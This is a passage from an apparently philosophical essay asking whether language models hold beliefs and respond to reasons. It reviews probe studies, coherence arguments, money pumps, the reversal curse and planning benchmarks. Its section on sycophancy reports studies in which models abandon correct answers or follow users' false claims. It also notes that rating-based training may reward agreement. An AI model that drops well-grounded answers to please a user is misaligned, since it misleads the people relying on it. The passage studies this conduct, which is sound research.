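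- uniformity: researchers can read it in the same way whether the subject is cities or numbers;
- use: the model relies on it, in the way one relies on a belief, to determine what it writes.

A state can meet each condition to different degrees. Human beliefs aren't perfectly coherent either, and Herrmann and Levinstein ask only for enough coherence to make talk of belief useful. Researchers can test whether a model uses a state by altering it, as Anthropic's researchers did with Texas and California. If pushing a model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood made the model recommend a newspaper for a walk in the rain, that would be evidence that it uses the representation.

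An early attempt to read beliefs from a model showed that accuracy alone isn't enough. Azaria and Mitchell had trained probes that distinguished true statements from false ones with high accuracy, but their examples contained no negations. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". On a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, roughly the level of random guessing, even when the probes had some training on other negated sentences. The probes had apparently detected something that accompanies truth in simple positive sentences, much as system C detected red banners instead of strikes.

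The fault might lie in the probes or in the models. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, tried to find out which by using the same four kinds of probe on eight models of increasing ability. They trained the probes on positive statements about six topics, including cities and inventors, and tested them on the negations. The probes failed on all six topics with Llama-2-7B, succeeded on four with two mid-sized models, and succeeded on all six with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Since the kinds of probe were the same, the improvement presumably came from the models. But success only meant doing better than chance, which is a low standard for a belief. *Truth is Universal* describes a classifier, designed after these failures, that separates simple true and false statements with 94% accuracy.

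The failed probes show that weaker models had no single, consistent marker of truth that these methods could find, and that stronger models come closer to having one. They don't show that language models lack beliefs. Even finding a perfect marker would not establish that the model uses it.

### Whether a model ought to be consistent

*Are language models rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes being irrational, which means falling short of a norm that applies to you, from being arational, which means the norm doesn't apply. Its example of something arational is a toaster, which has no consistent view of the world but isn't required to have one. A person who believes that Paris both is and isn't in France, by contrast, is irrational. Before we call a language model irrational for contradicting itself, we need some reason to think it ought to be consistent.

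Their argument starts with what makes a belief defective. A person who isn't head chef at a French restaurant makes no mistake by imagining that she is, but she does make one by believing it. Truth is the standard of correctness for belief, and because the world contains no contradictions, at least one of two contradictory beliefs must fail to meet it.

A different standard applies to a base model, whose internal states work properly if they help it predict text. People constantly contradict one another in the text it learns from, so a base model that says one thing in one context and the opposite in another may be working properly. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that base models are generally arational. But if developers train a model further for truthfulness, truth can become part of what its states are for, and then norms of coherence apply. The same could happen if a camera connected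 the model to the world, or if developers selected its training text for truth.

The argument extends to degrees of confidence, which philosophers call credences. Hofweber and colleagues measure a model's credence in a claim by asking whether it is the case and comparing the probabilities of the possible replies:

credence = P(assent) ÷ (P(assent) + P(dissent))

If "yes" and its equivalents have a probability of 0.6, "no" and its equivalents have 0.2, and evasive replies have the rest, the credence in the claim is 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. Coherence then requires a credence of 0.25 in the claim's negation.

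Suppose a model instead has a credence of 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and 0.6 that it won't. A common measure of inaccuracy adds up the squared distances from the truth, counting a true claim as 1 and a false one as 0. The model scores 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 whether or not it rains. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 would be more accurate, scoring 0.50 in either case. The philosopher James Joyce proved that incoherent credences like these always have a coherent alternative that is more accurate in every possible case. This gives a system a reason to be coherent if it aims at truth, but perhaps not if it aims only to predict text.

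A critic who calls a chatbot irrational because it contradicts itself grants that norms of rationality apply to it. A critic who instead calls it arational, meaning that those norms don't apply, has to show that later training didn't make truth one of its aims, and contradictions alone can't show that. Hofweber and colleagues add that a chatbot has two conflicting tasks, to be truthful and to model inconsistent text, so it is hard to tell whether a given contradiction is a failure to be truthful or a success at modelling the text. They propose training models on text whose consistency researchers control.

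They also acknowledge that human raters reward answers they believe are true, which aren't always true. Raters may also reward agreement, so a model trained on their ratings may learn to agree with them.

### When a user merely objects

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to go along with its user even when the user is wrong. *Not One Belief* (2026) describes earlier research that found it in many commercial assistants and traced it partly to people preferring responses that agreed with them. The simplest test is to ask "Are you sure?" after a correct answer and see whether the model abandons it.

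A model that changes its answer may be correcting a mistake. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) reports an experiment that counted changes from wrong answers to right ones as well as from right to wrong. The researchers asked models questions with four possible answers, challenged each answer without giving any information, let the model write a reply and then recorded its final choice. In three settings with Qwen models, accuracy fell by 0.1 to 2.6 percentage points when replies were limited to 96 tokens, though only one drop was statistically significant. When the limit was 1,024 tokens, accuracy rose by 3.8 to 5.7 points.

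Whether a challenge helps depends on how often the model was right to begin with. Suppose a share *a* of its first answers are right, and that after a challenge it corrects a share *c* of the wrong ones and abandons a share *k* of the right ones. Its accuracy changes by

(1 − a)c − ak

Challenging a model's answers raises its accuracy when its initial accuracy *a* is below c/(c + k), where *c* is the share of wrong answers it corrects and *k* is the share of right answers it abandons. If a model corrects 30% of its wrong answers and abandons 10% of its right ones, the threshold is an initial accuracy of 75%. A challenge would raise its accuracy from 60% to 66%, but lower it from 90% to 84%. So a model can lose accuracy under challenge even when it corrects a larger share of its wrong answers than it abandons of its right ones.

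Overall accuracy doesn't show whether the model treats an objection as evidence. An objection can be evidence that an answer is wrong, since people tend to object more often to wrong answers than to right ones. Suppose users object to 60% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones. By Bayes' rule, an objection then divides the odds that an answer is right by three. A model that was 90% confident should drop to 75% and keep its answer, while one that was 60% confident should drop to 33% and reconsider. If users object equally often to right and wrong answers, an objection is not evidence, and a model that changes its answer because of one is yielding to pressure.

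A model that responds to testimony should therefore give up weakly held answers more readily than firm ones. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) tested this on correct answers, sorted by how certain the model had been. After "Are you sure?", the released models abandoned more than half of their least certain answers, but also between 6% and 52% of their most certain fifth. When the user replied "I think the answer is X", the models followed the suggestion between 61% and 100% of the time. OLMo-2, Mistral Instruct and Llama-3.1 Instruct gave way about as readily whether they had been certain or not, which the paper calls compliance. Qwen2.5 Instruct nearly always followed the user on its least certain answers, but only about a quarter of the time on its most certain ones.

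We would expect Qwen's pattern from a model that treats the user's opinion as evidence, though one that gives it a lot of weight. The other three models' pattern counts against their receptivity to reasons, because the strength of their grounds made little difference to whether they kept the answer. A further test would be to vary how reliable the user seems, since a model that responds to testimony should yield less to someone who admits to guessing than to an expert.

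*Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models changed 4–11% of their answers when the user asked "Are you sure?" and 15–34% when the user made a false claim. Some of this difference is reasonable, because a definite claim is stronger evidence than a question.

A user may also offer an argument. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) followed each problem with a wrong answer and a justification for it. The most persuasive justifications included wrong solutions that another model had produced. DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 Plus did very well without suggestions but were highly vulnerable to these justifications, and skill at the problems was only weakly related to resistance. Giving way to an argument is less damaging to the claim that reasons can guide a model than giving way to "Are you sure?", because someone taken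 in by a plausible but faulty proof has still considered a reason, even though she misjudged it.

### The money pump

Goldstein argues that incoherent choices are built into language models, whether they always give the most probable answer or pick one at random in proportion to the probabilities. He also argues that anyone who notices this incoherence can exploit it to take money from the model.

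Suppose a model has to choose between pairs of three prizes, A, B and C. Its probabilities behave as if it were unsure which of these rankings to express:

| Ranking, best first | Probability |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 40% |
| B, C, A | 20% |
| C, A, B | 20% |
| C, B, A | 20% |

When someone asks the model to choose between A and B, it answers "A" with a probability of 60%, the total for the rankings that put A higher (40% + 20%). In the same way, it chooses B over C with a probability of 60%, and C over A with a probability of 60%. If the model always gives its most probable answer, it chooses A over B, B over C and C over A.

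Suppose that the model owns A and will pay $1 to swap a prize for one it prefers. A trader gives it C for A and $1, then B for C and $1, then A for B and $1. The model has A again and is $3 poorer. After 100 rounds of this, which is called a money pump, it has lost $300. If the model instead picks its answers at random, it will refuse some of the swaps, but the trader can keep offering them.

Bets can exploit a model in the same way. Suppose that A and B are now two events that can't both happen, and that the model divides its probability between three views of how likely they are:

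| Probability of the view | Chance of A | Chance of B | Chance of A or B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| 30% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| 30% | 20% | 10% | 30% |

The most probable answers are 30% for A and 40% for B. But for "A or B" the most probable answer is 30%, because two of the views agree on it. If each bet pays $100, the model will buy a bet on A for $30 and one on B for $40, and sell a bet on "A or B" for $30. It loses $40 whatever happens, because if A or B happens it wins $100 on one bet and pays out $100 on another, and if neither happens no bet pays. A person who was equally unsure could average the three views, weighted by their probabilities, and get 21% for A, 25% for B and 46% for "A or B", which add up correctly.

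### Which systems the proof covers

Goldstein's argument doesn't depend on the details of the network. It assumes that the model selects its answers according to their probabilities, and that those probabilities respect meaning, so that logically related questions get matching answers. It also assumes that the model is uncertain in the right way and that the questions come in separate conversations, because within one conversation the model can read its earlier answers and make the next one consistent with them.

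Uncertainty alone doesn't produce a cycle if the model always gives its most probable answer. If it gave 40% probability to the ranking A > B > C, 30% to A > C > B and 30% to B > A > C, it would prefer A to B, B to C and A to C, and the trader couldn't profit. Goldstein expects a model that spreads its probability over enough rankings to have a cycle somewhere, but that also depends on how the probability is distributed among them.

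He regards later training, including reinforcement learning from human feedback, as irrelevant because the trained model still produces probabilities and selects its output from them. He is right about the mechanism, but his reasons for expecting the right kind of uncertainty come mainly from text prediction. People write different things, so a good predictor spreads its probability over many continuations, and pretraining discourages extreme predictions. With reinforcement learning, developers could instead reward consistent choices, and the probability of an answer would then depend partly on how well it served a goal. A model that selects tokens by probability could also reason before answering, write down the three views of A and B, average them and reply "21%", as the person did.

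The argument therefore shows how models trained by reinforcement could be exploitable, not that they must be. To find out whether they are, researchers would have to measure how often the models' choices form cycles. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) offers related evidence about whether a model has orderly preferences. The researchers placed a model in a small grid world, inferred from its moves how much it preferred each situation, and used these preferences to predict other moves. The predictions were right for only 29.2% of moves made before reasoning, but for 45.2% of moves made after it. Measured the same way, an ideal planner's moves were considerably more orderly. Some of the model's shortfall may come from randomness in how it selected its moves, and disorderly preferences needn't be cyclical.

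Human preferences can be money-pumped too. Goldstein notes that many researchers think they are sometimes intransitive, so that a person prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and most of Tversky and Kahneman's students chose a pair of gambles that was plainly worse than another on offer. He therefore doesn't claim that a single cycle rules out beliefs and desires. He argues that we can explain a person's lapses as noise or specific biases that interfere with the pursuit of her goals, whereas token probabilities explain everything a language model does. This last step is weak because the explanation would fit any output, as would "it only predicts the next token". It leaves open whether something like a goal helped to produce the probabilities.

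### Judging one option best and choosing another

A model can also reach a sound judgement and then fail to act on it. Researchers call this the knowing-doing gap, and *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) describes a way to measure it. The model repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payoffs. Before each choice, it calculates a score for every option from the results so far and is supposed to take the one with the highest score. The researchers check the calculation and the choice separately.

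*PaperGuide* (2026) used this test with three options, 64 environments and 50 choices in each. Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct reasoned correctly on 13.7% of steps, and on those steps it chose the best option 41.6% of the time. A model that ignored its own calculation and chose at random would have chosen it about 33% of the time. After further training for a different task, reading research papers, the model reasoned correctly on 16.5% of steps and chose the best option on 50.3% of those. So the model's judgement had at most a modest influence on its choice, and training strengthened that influence. These are small models, and the figures may not carry over to leading ones.

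A medical experiment appears to show a larger gap. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) reports a test of another small Qwen model on case descriptions written by doctors, some of which contained a hazard. A probe of the model's internal activity had a 98.2% chance of ranking a random hazardous case above a random harmless one, but the model's written answers flagged only 45.1% of the hazards. The paper subtracts one figure from the other and reports a gap of 53 points between the model's knowledge and its actions, but the two figures measure different things. A model that flagged a hazard only when its confidence was very high could produce both. Even so, the model missed more than half the hazards although information about them was present, which counts against its meeting Herrmann and Levinstein's condition of use.

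In *The Knowledge-Behaviour Disconnect in LLM-based Chatbots*, the philosopher Jan Broersen (2025) makes the broader claim that what chatbots can tell us is never the basis for how they behave in conversation. For example, a chatbot can recite the rules of chess perfectly and then make an illegal move, or apologise for a mistake and then repeat it. Broersen also got a chatbot to agree that it should comply with special requests, but it still replied when he asked it to stop responding.

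The last example is weak because the software requires a reply to every message. Broersen answers that the chatbot should then have said so. His main argument is a thought experiment in which developers train a model on books that state the rules of chess wrongly but record only legal games. The model would play legally but recite false rules, and nothing in it would detect the conflict. Broersen concludes that in ordinary models, too, knowledge and behaviour agree only because they agreed in the people who wrote the text, and that more training would hide the disconnect without removing it.

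The thought experiment shows that a model could be disconnected in this way, but not that every model is. Many people speak their native language well but state its grammar wrongly, and it doesn't follow that nothing they know guides what they do. There is also evidence against "never". When Kalai and colleagues told models about a penalty for wrong answers, the models declined more questions. Broersen admits that a model's behaviour can depend on the content of instructions in its prompt. Since a model's own reasoning becomes part of its input, its stated conclusions can affect its behaviour in the same way, though the knowing-doing experiments suggest that they do so unreliably.

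Broersen also considers the objection that people don't always act on the views they express. He replies that when someone points out the conflict, people offer reasons or excuses, reflect, and change either their behaviour or their view, whereas a chatbot apologises because training has taught it to apologise when users complain. This is a fair description of how the two respond after a failure, but it doesn't show that the original failure was of a different kind.

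When a model fails to choose the option it has judged best, the closest human parallel is weakness of will, which is acting against one's own better judgement. Fischer and Ravizza's moderate responsiveness allows for weakness of will, because it requires an agent to react to a sufficient reason in only one scenario. A model that often fails in this way could also meet that condition.

The weak-willed shoplifter acts against his judgement because he wants the goods, so we can predict that he would leave them if the penalty were high enough. In the grid-world study, a model sometimes reported correctly that a wall blocked its way and then chose to move into it, with no evident temptation to do so. To find out whether such a failure resembles weakness of will, researchers could raise the penalty for hitting a wall and see whether the model's moves follow its reports more closely. If they do,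 its judgement has some influence on its choices. If no penalty makes any difference, Broersen's description fits better, and the report about the wall is just text that doesn't affect what the model does. Improvement after further training wouldn't answer this question, because training changes the mechanism that Fischer and Ravizza's test holds fixed.

### Which thing is supposed to be consistent

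If Anna says that walnuts are dangerous and Ben says that they are safe, neither has contradicted themselves. Likewise, two conflicting answers from a chatbot count as a contradiction only if they come from the same agent. That agent could be the network, whose fixed weights produce every conversation; the assistant character, which developers try to keep the same across conversations; or a single conversation, in which each reply builds on the text so far.

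The choice of agent affects which failures count. Goldstein allows that a model which is incoherent across conversations might still be coherent within each one, and he distinguishes the agent of the model from the agent of the context. If the agent is the conversation, his money pump no longer works, and different answers to reworded questions in separate chats are like disagreements between Anna and Ben. If the agent is the network or the assistant character, these failures are still contradictions. But when a model abandons a firm answer after "Are you sure?", or chooses against a judgement it has just written down, it does so within one conversation, so these failures count whichever agent we choose.

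In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) think instability is potentially the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs and desires. They suggest two replies. One is that each session produces a new agent, so the agent in a chat about chess wants to win, while the agent in a chat about poetry doesn't care about winning. The other is that a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, explains the changing answers, and that the model doesn't always say what it believes.

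A goal of pleasing the user would explain sycophancy well. Reasons of a sort would then guide the model, but they would be reasons for pleasing someone rather than for thinking the answer true. The hypothesis needs independent tests, since almost any answer might please somebody. For example, a model with this goal should keep its answer under challenge more often when the user has made clear that they dislike being humoured.

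Goldstein and Levinstein leave open whether models have dispositions to act that are stable enough for belief and desire. They see some evidence for this in programs that use a language model to write software. These programs break a goal into parts, write and test code, and change the plan when a test fails, and it is easy to describe this behaviour in terms of beliefs and intentions. But they also note that users set the goals, that each session usually starts from nothing, and that training seems to leave a patchwork of tendencies sensitive to the prompt. They propose testing whether a model's strategy in a game stays the same when the prompt changes. *AI Wellbeing* argues, more optimistically, that language agents can have both beliefs and desires on almost all the theories of belief and desire it considers. Even if so, many existing agents could be too unstable to qualify.

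People's beliefs aren't perfectly consistent either. The philosopher David Lewis recalled that he once believed Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, the railway nearby ran roughly north to south, and the two were roughly parallel. He had never put the three beliefs together. Some philosophers conclude that human belief is divided into fragments, each internally consistent and guiding what we do in different circumstances.

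A language model might be similarly fragmented, using one body of information to recite the rules of chess and another to play. Herrmann and Levinstein mention evidence that one model represented truth differently for positive and negative statements about cities. But fragmentation excuses a contradiction only if each fragment reliably guides behaviour in circumstances we can specify. Lewis would have given the same directions along Nassau Street every time someone asked. A model whose answer changes with a trivial rewording, or from one attempt to the next, lacks that reliability.

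Lewis also revised his beliefs once he noticed the conflict. The gains from longer replies in *Room to Reconsider* suggest that models can sometimes do something similar when they have room to think, although in that paper a user's challenge prompted the revision. A closer comparison would show a model its conflicting answers from two separate conversations and test whether it keeps the better-supported one, regardless of which it reads last.

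## Reasoning failures and whether models infer or recall

Anna knows that her guest is allergic to walnuts, and she avoids the walnut oil in the cupboard. She may have worked out that the oil is unsafe, or remembered it from a list of foods to avoid. We could test this with a sauce that contains ground walnuts but isn't on the list. She will see that the sauce is unsafe if she can infer, but she may serve it if she can only recall the list.

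Language models learn from an enormous amount of text in which people state their conclusions. If a model only reproduces those conclusions, then reasons guided the people who wrote the text, and the model merely conforms to those reasons. Critics have used three failures to argue that models only reproduce conclusions. Models couldn't reverse a fact they had learned, couldn't plan how to rearrange a few blocks, and gave the standard answer to altered versions of well-known puzzles.

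### The reversal curse

A model can learn a fact in one order and fail to use it in the other, as the question about the first woman in space showed. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The Reversal Curse* with invented celebrities, because the training text might already state real facts in both orders. They trained GPT-3 further on sentences such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne", along with paraphrases that kept the description before the name.

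For facts that had the description before the name in training, the largest GPT-3 model was right 96.7% of the time when asked for the name and 0.1% of the time when asked for the description. For facts that had the name first, the model never produced the right name from the description, and it gave the right name no higher a probability than a random one.

GPT-4 showed a milder version with real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent's name, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. For example, it could say that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is.

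Berglund and colleagues see this as a basic failure of logical deduction in training. They say it doesn't come from a failure to understand logic, because GPT-4 infers "B is A" when its prompt contains "A is B". They tentatively suggest that training on "A is B" adjusts the model so that A leads to B, without requiring B to lead to A.

The reversal curse is therefore weak evidence that models can't infer, but it does count against their receptivity to reasons. Suppose Anna remembered her guest's allergy whenever she thought about him, but never thought of him when she reached for the walnuts. She could infer from the allergy that she should leave the walnuts out, and still put them in the cake because she didn't think of it while baking.

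Cappelen and Dever suspect that people have the same trouble. Someone interested in Tom Cruise may keep something like a mental file on him that includes his mother's name, but have no file on her. That could explain a drop from 79% to 33%, but hardly one from 96.7% to 0.1%. People find it harder to recite the alphabet backwards than forwards, but Berglund and colleagues know of no human effect as stark as the one they found.

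A much newer model still fails the original test. Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026), in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on the same invented celebrities, and it failed the reversed questions even with 16 attempts at each. They then used reinforcement learning to teach it to reason about what it had learned before answering. It then answered some of the questions correctly by proposing a name, recalling that person's description and checking whether it matched the one in the question. This works around the reversal curse but doesn't remove it, because each check still goes from name to description, the order the model learned. The model often failed to propose the right name or checked it badly, and it did much worse than when the facts were in its prompt.

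The same training worked far better on conclusions that combine two facts. The researchers taught the model invented equivalents of "dogs are mammals" and "mammals are warm-blooded" in separate documents, then tested whether it would infer the equivalent of "dogs are warm-blooded". After learning to reason, it did about as well as when all the facts were in its prompt. It also did well on a second set of facts that the researchers had left out of the reasoning practice. Recall can't easily explain this, because the training documents didn't contain the conclusions.

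Training also affects how badly models do on reversals. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (2026) reports some success from training models to fill in hidden words, in settings where ordinary next-token training fails. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026), Ma, Huang and colleagues raised a small model's success rate from near zero to 50% by changing its training data.

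Leading models now have only slight trouble reversing real facts. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. Of the facts GPT-5 could complete when shown the original passage, it recalled 82.9% without reasoning first when the question followed the order of the passage, and 74% when the question reversed it. Reasoning first reduced the gap from nine percentage points to two. These results aren't exactly comparable with those for the invented celebrities, since GPT-5's training text may well state many of the real facts in both orders.

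Calderon and colleagues also found that reversed questions were no harder than direct ones when models could choose from several answers. They conclude that models associate the two halves of a fact in both directions and only have trouble retrieving one from the other. The multiple-choice result doesn't quite establish this. If a model is asked which band first played at a certain club and sees "Oasis" among the options, it can recall where Oasis first played, so it doesn't have to recall the band from the club.

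### Planning in Blocks World

In Blocks World, a classic test for planning programs, a hand moves blocks one at a time and can't lift a block that has another on top of it. Suppose a red block is on a blue one, a yellow block is on an orange one, and the goal is to have the orange block on the red one. The shortest plan is to take the yellow block off, put it down, pick up the orange block and stack it on the red one.

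*On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023) tested two versions of GPT-3 and another model, BLOOM, on problems like this. Only about 3% of the models' plans worked. Human participants did substantially better, and the researchers concluded that language models can't plan by themselves. The same group developed a standard set of tests, *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022), which they later expanded. GPT-4 solved 34.3% of 600 Blocks World problems.

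Even those successes might have depended on familiar words, since people have written a great deal about picking things up and stacking them. The researchers therefore made a disguised version that replaces the ordinary terms with misleading words or random strings. The prompt still states all the rules, and the solutions are the same apart from the names. The new names make no difference to an ordinary planning program.

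Language models solved fewer planning problems when the wording was disguised. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) tested ten models that had no special training in reasoning. The best of them, Llama 3.1 405B, solved 62.6% of the original problems, but none of the ten reached 5% on the disguised ones. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model with such training, solved 97.8% of the original problems, 52.8% of those disguised with misleading words and 37.3% of those disguised with random strings.

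### The approximate retrieval hypothesis

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist and co-author of all three papers, attributes these results to approximate retrieval. On this hypothesis, a standard language model produces text resembling what followed similar prompts in its training data. The output can be new because the match is only approximate. The rival hypothesis is that the model infers its plan from the rules and the starting position, using a method that would work for any problem of the same form.

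Both hypotheses predict success on familiar problems, but only approximate retrieval predicts failure when the names are changed. A model that infers might struggle with unfamiliar names at first, but it should recover if the prompt includes a key for translating them back, because language models are good at translation and it could translate the problem before solving it. Valmeekam and colleagues gave GPT-4 such a key, and it still solved only 10% of the disguised problems. This is good evidence that GPT-4 wasn't inferring its solutions from the rules.

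A decline on longer problems is harder to interpret. When problems needed 20 to 40 steps instead of 2 to 16, o1-preview's success rate fell from 97.8% to 23.6%. Approximate retrieval would explain this if long plans are rarer in the training data. But a model that infers and sometimes slips would also decline. If it gets each step right with a probability q, independently of the others, then for a plan of n steps

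P(whole plan right) = qⁿ

The chance of getting each step right, q, is lowest if every short problem needed only two steps, and even then it is about 98.9%. At that rate, even 40-step plans should succeed 64% of the time. The actual decline was much steeper, so random slips at a constant rate can't explain it. Recall might, but so might other causes. The longer problems had up to 20 blocks to track, which may have made each step harder, and o1-preview seemed to have a limit on how much it could write before answering.

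The proponents of the hypothesis that models recall rather than infer did not extend it to every model. Valmeekam and colleagues described o1 as a new kind of system, apparently trained to be an "approximate reasoner". Their evidence against planning by GPT-4-generation models therefore doesn't settle whether later models infer.

### Planning by newer models

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, set much harder problems. They generated 360 new tasks from eight areas, including Blocks World problems with up to 477 blocks, and checked every plan with a program. They also gave the models versions with random strings in place of all the names. These are the numbers of tasks solved:

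| System | Ordinary names | Random strings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Best conventional planning program | 234 | 234 |

GPT-4.1 behaved as we would expect of a model that relies on approximate retrieval. GPT-5 lost about a quarter of its successes, so it still relied on meaningful names to some extent, while Gemini 3.1 Pro lost only 6%.

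Gemini's success on tasks disguised with random strings doesn't seem to have depended on recognising familiar problems and recalling what it had learned about them. Its written reasoning shows that it consistently recognised the problem in four of the eight areas, for example by identifying a task about pushing boxes around a grid as the computer game Sokoban, and never did in the other four. If its success depended on recognition, the random strings should have lowered its score more in the areas it didn't recognise. But it solved seven fewer tasks in each group, going from 104 to 97 in the areas it recognised and from 141 to 134 in the others.

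Gemini may still have recalled a method. In Blocks World, it often put every block on the table and then built the required stacks, a well-known strategy that its training text could easily have described. But the same strategy applies to any arrangement of blocks, so the model had to work out which block to move next in each problem, just as a student who remembers how to do long division still has to work through each calculation.

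Results on the older disguised problems are less consistent. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that Gemini 3 Flash solved 97% of them without outside tools, while GPT-5.4 solved 33.3%. GPT-5.4 averaged about 28% across four sets of PlanBench problems, and the smaller and older GPT-5-mini averaged 76.6%. GPT-5-mini is probably not that much better at planning, so the test conditions, such as how long each model reasoned, may explain part of the difference. Even so, one current model's success at disguised problems doesn't guarantee that another will succeed.

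### Altered puzzles

Cappelen and Dever report that ChatGPT solved the old puzzle in which a farmer has to take a fox, a chicken and a bag of grain across a river in a boat that holds only one of them besides him. If he leaves the fox with the chicken, or the chicken with the grain, one will eat the other. When they said that the boat was large enough for everything, ChatGPT gave the same series of crossings, although the farmer could have taken everything across at once.

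In another version, the grain would also eat the fox. Whichever item the farmer takes first, he leaves behind two that he can't leave together, so the puzzle has no solution. ChatGPT gave the usual solution again. When the user pointed out the problem, it changed which item went first. It kept doing this and never replied that no choice would work.

Critics infer that ChatGPT was only producing text that fitted the familiar puzzle, not reasoning about the farmer. Cappelen and Dever's examples come without scores, so they don't show how common such failures are. Valmeekam and colleagues measured something similar by making the goals of 100 Blocks World problems impossible. o1-preview identified the problem as unsolvable in 27% of cases and produced a full, necessarily wrong plan in 54%.

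In their survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, Song, Han and Goodman (2026) connect such errors with a weakness in inhibitory control, the ability to suppress a habitual response when the situation calls for another. They report that models often keep applying learned patterns after the context has changed. For example, GPT-4o and o1-mini could pass many standard tests of reasoning about other people's beliefs, but small changes to the tests still disrupted their performance. Millière and Buckner add that models capable of advanced mathematics can still get trick questions wrong, such as variations on whether a kilogram of metal is heavier than a kilogram of feathers.

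Altering a puzzle tests something different from disguising it. A disguised puzzle has the same solution but looks unfamiliar, so a model that relies on familiar wording will struggle. If the puzzle is instead altered so that it looks familiar but has a different solution, recall produces a wrong answer. Gemini's success with random strings shows that it can solve problems without familiar names, but not that it can avoid being misled by them. A model might have a sound general method and still fail an altered puzzle because it gives the remembered answer instead of using that method.

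This would explain why ChatGPT solved the large-boat version once the user told it to read carefully, but it would not excuse the original failure. The size of the boat is a decisive reason to cross once, just as a rail strike is a decisive reason to take the bus. A model that gives the same answer whatever the boat's size isn't responding to that reason.

### Evidence from inside the networks

Researchers can also look for inference in a network's internal activity. Millière and Buckner use the philosopher Nicholas Shea's distinction between two kinds of computation. One depends on particular content, as when a model has learned that "cat" follows "Curiosity killed the". The other applies the same procedure whatever the content, as when someone concludes "q" from "p" and "if p then q".

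Networks of the type used for language models can learn the second kind. Wu and colleagues trained one on short computer programs in which variables refer to one another. If a program sets a to 7, b to a, and c to b, then finding the value of c means following the chain back to 7. At first, the network used shallow shortcuts that depended on the programs' content. With more training, it learned a way to pass information along the chain that worked for any variables and values. The researchers confirmed this by altering the network's internal activity and observing the effects. But they trained it only on such programs, so the result doesn't show whether chatbots do the same.

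Kim and colleagues studied language models using syllogisms, arguments such as "All birds can fly; penguins are birds; so penguins can fly", which is valid even though its conclusion is false. Millière and Buckner report that the models formed a circuit, a group of components that work together, which handled syllogisms regardless of their subject. When a valid conclusion conflicted with knowledge stored elsewhere in the model, that knowledge could override the circuit. Similarly, people are more willing to accept an argument when they believe its conclusion.

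A model can therefore both infer and recall, and the two processes can compete. This makes it more plausible that a remembered solution overrides a working method in the altered river crossing, although Kim and colleagues studied syllogisms, and their finding doesn't establish what happens with other puzzles. It also means that such a failure doesn't show that the model lacks a general method.

A model may also rely on many local rules of thumb, as the Othello network does. Researchers call such a collection a "bag of heuristics". A network that uses one doesn't need to have seen a position before, so it isn't simply recalling games. We would expect it to do well in most new positions and to make strange mistakes where its rules conflict.

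Whether approximate matching counts as inference depends on the definition. Millière and Buckner describe a strict definition, from the philosophers Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, that requires sentence-like representations and logical rules. They also describe a permissive one, under which judging by similarity can count as inference if the procedure is flexible enough. Under this permissive definition, some approximate matching would be a modest form of reasoning.

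Guidance by reasons doesn't require inference in the strict sense. A driver who judges distance by how blurred things look is responding to a reason, as long as she can allow for the blur that rain causes. A model that relies on a bag of heuristics could respond to reasons in the same way if its answers changed appropriately when the relevant considerations changed. But nothing ensures that they will do so in every case, and a high average score can hide the exceptions.

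### Mathematical proofs and practical planning

The recall hypothesis is weakest where the training data are unlikely to contain the answer. Millière and Buckner report that models are increasingly good at advanced mathematics competition problems, which require valid step-by-step proofs. Organisers usually write new problems for each competition, so a model can't normally have memorised the proofs.

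Someone who favours recall could answer that the models retrieve known techniques and recombine them. They may do this, as mathematicians do, but someone or something still has to choose techniques that fit the new problem. Approximate retrieval could explain a plausible-looking solution to a new problem much more easily than a correct one.

Success rates can be much lower even on practical tasks. La Malfa and colleagues also tested models on finding a meeting time that suits several people's calendars and on planning a trip through several cities when only some have direct flights between them. GPT-5.4, without outside tools, solved 82.9% of the calendar problems but only 5.3% of the trip problems. Gemini 3 Flash solved 93% and 98.4%, respectively.

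Gemini's result means such trips aren't too hard for language models in general. We can't tell from GPT-5.4's low score which reasons it missed, because a single mistake about a flight or a date can spoil a whole itinerary. To find out, researchers could add or remove one flight and see whether the model changes its plan accordingly.

### Which domain should decide

People often reason better about some subjects than others. A brilliant mathematician may be a poor judge of which results matter to a client, and we conclude that she is receptive to a narrower range of reasons than we had hoped. Coates and Swenson's account of degrees allows for this.

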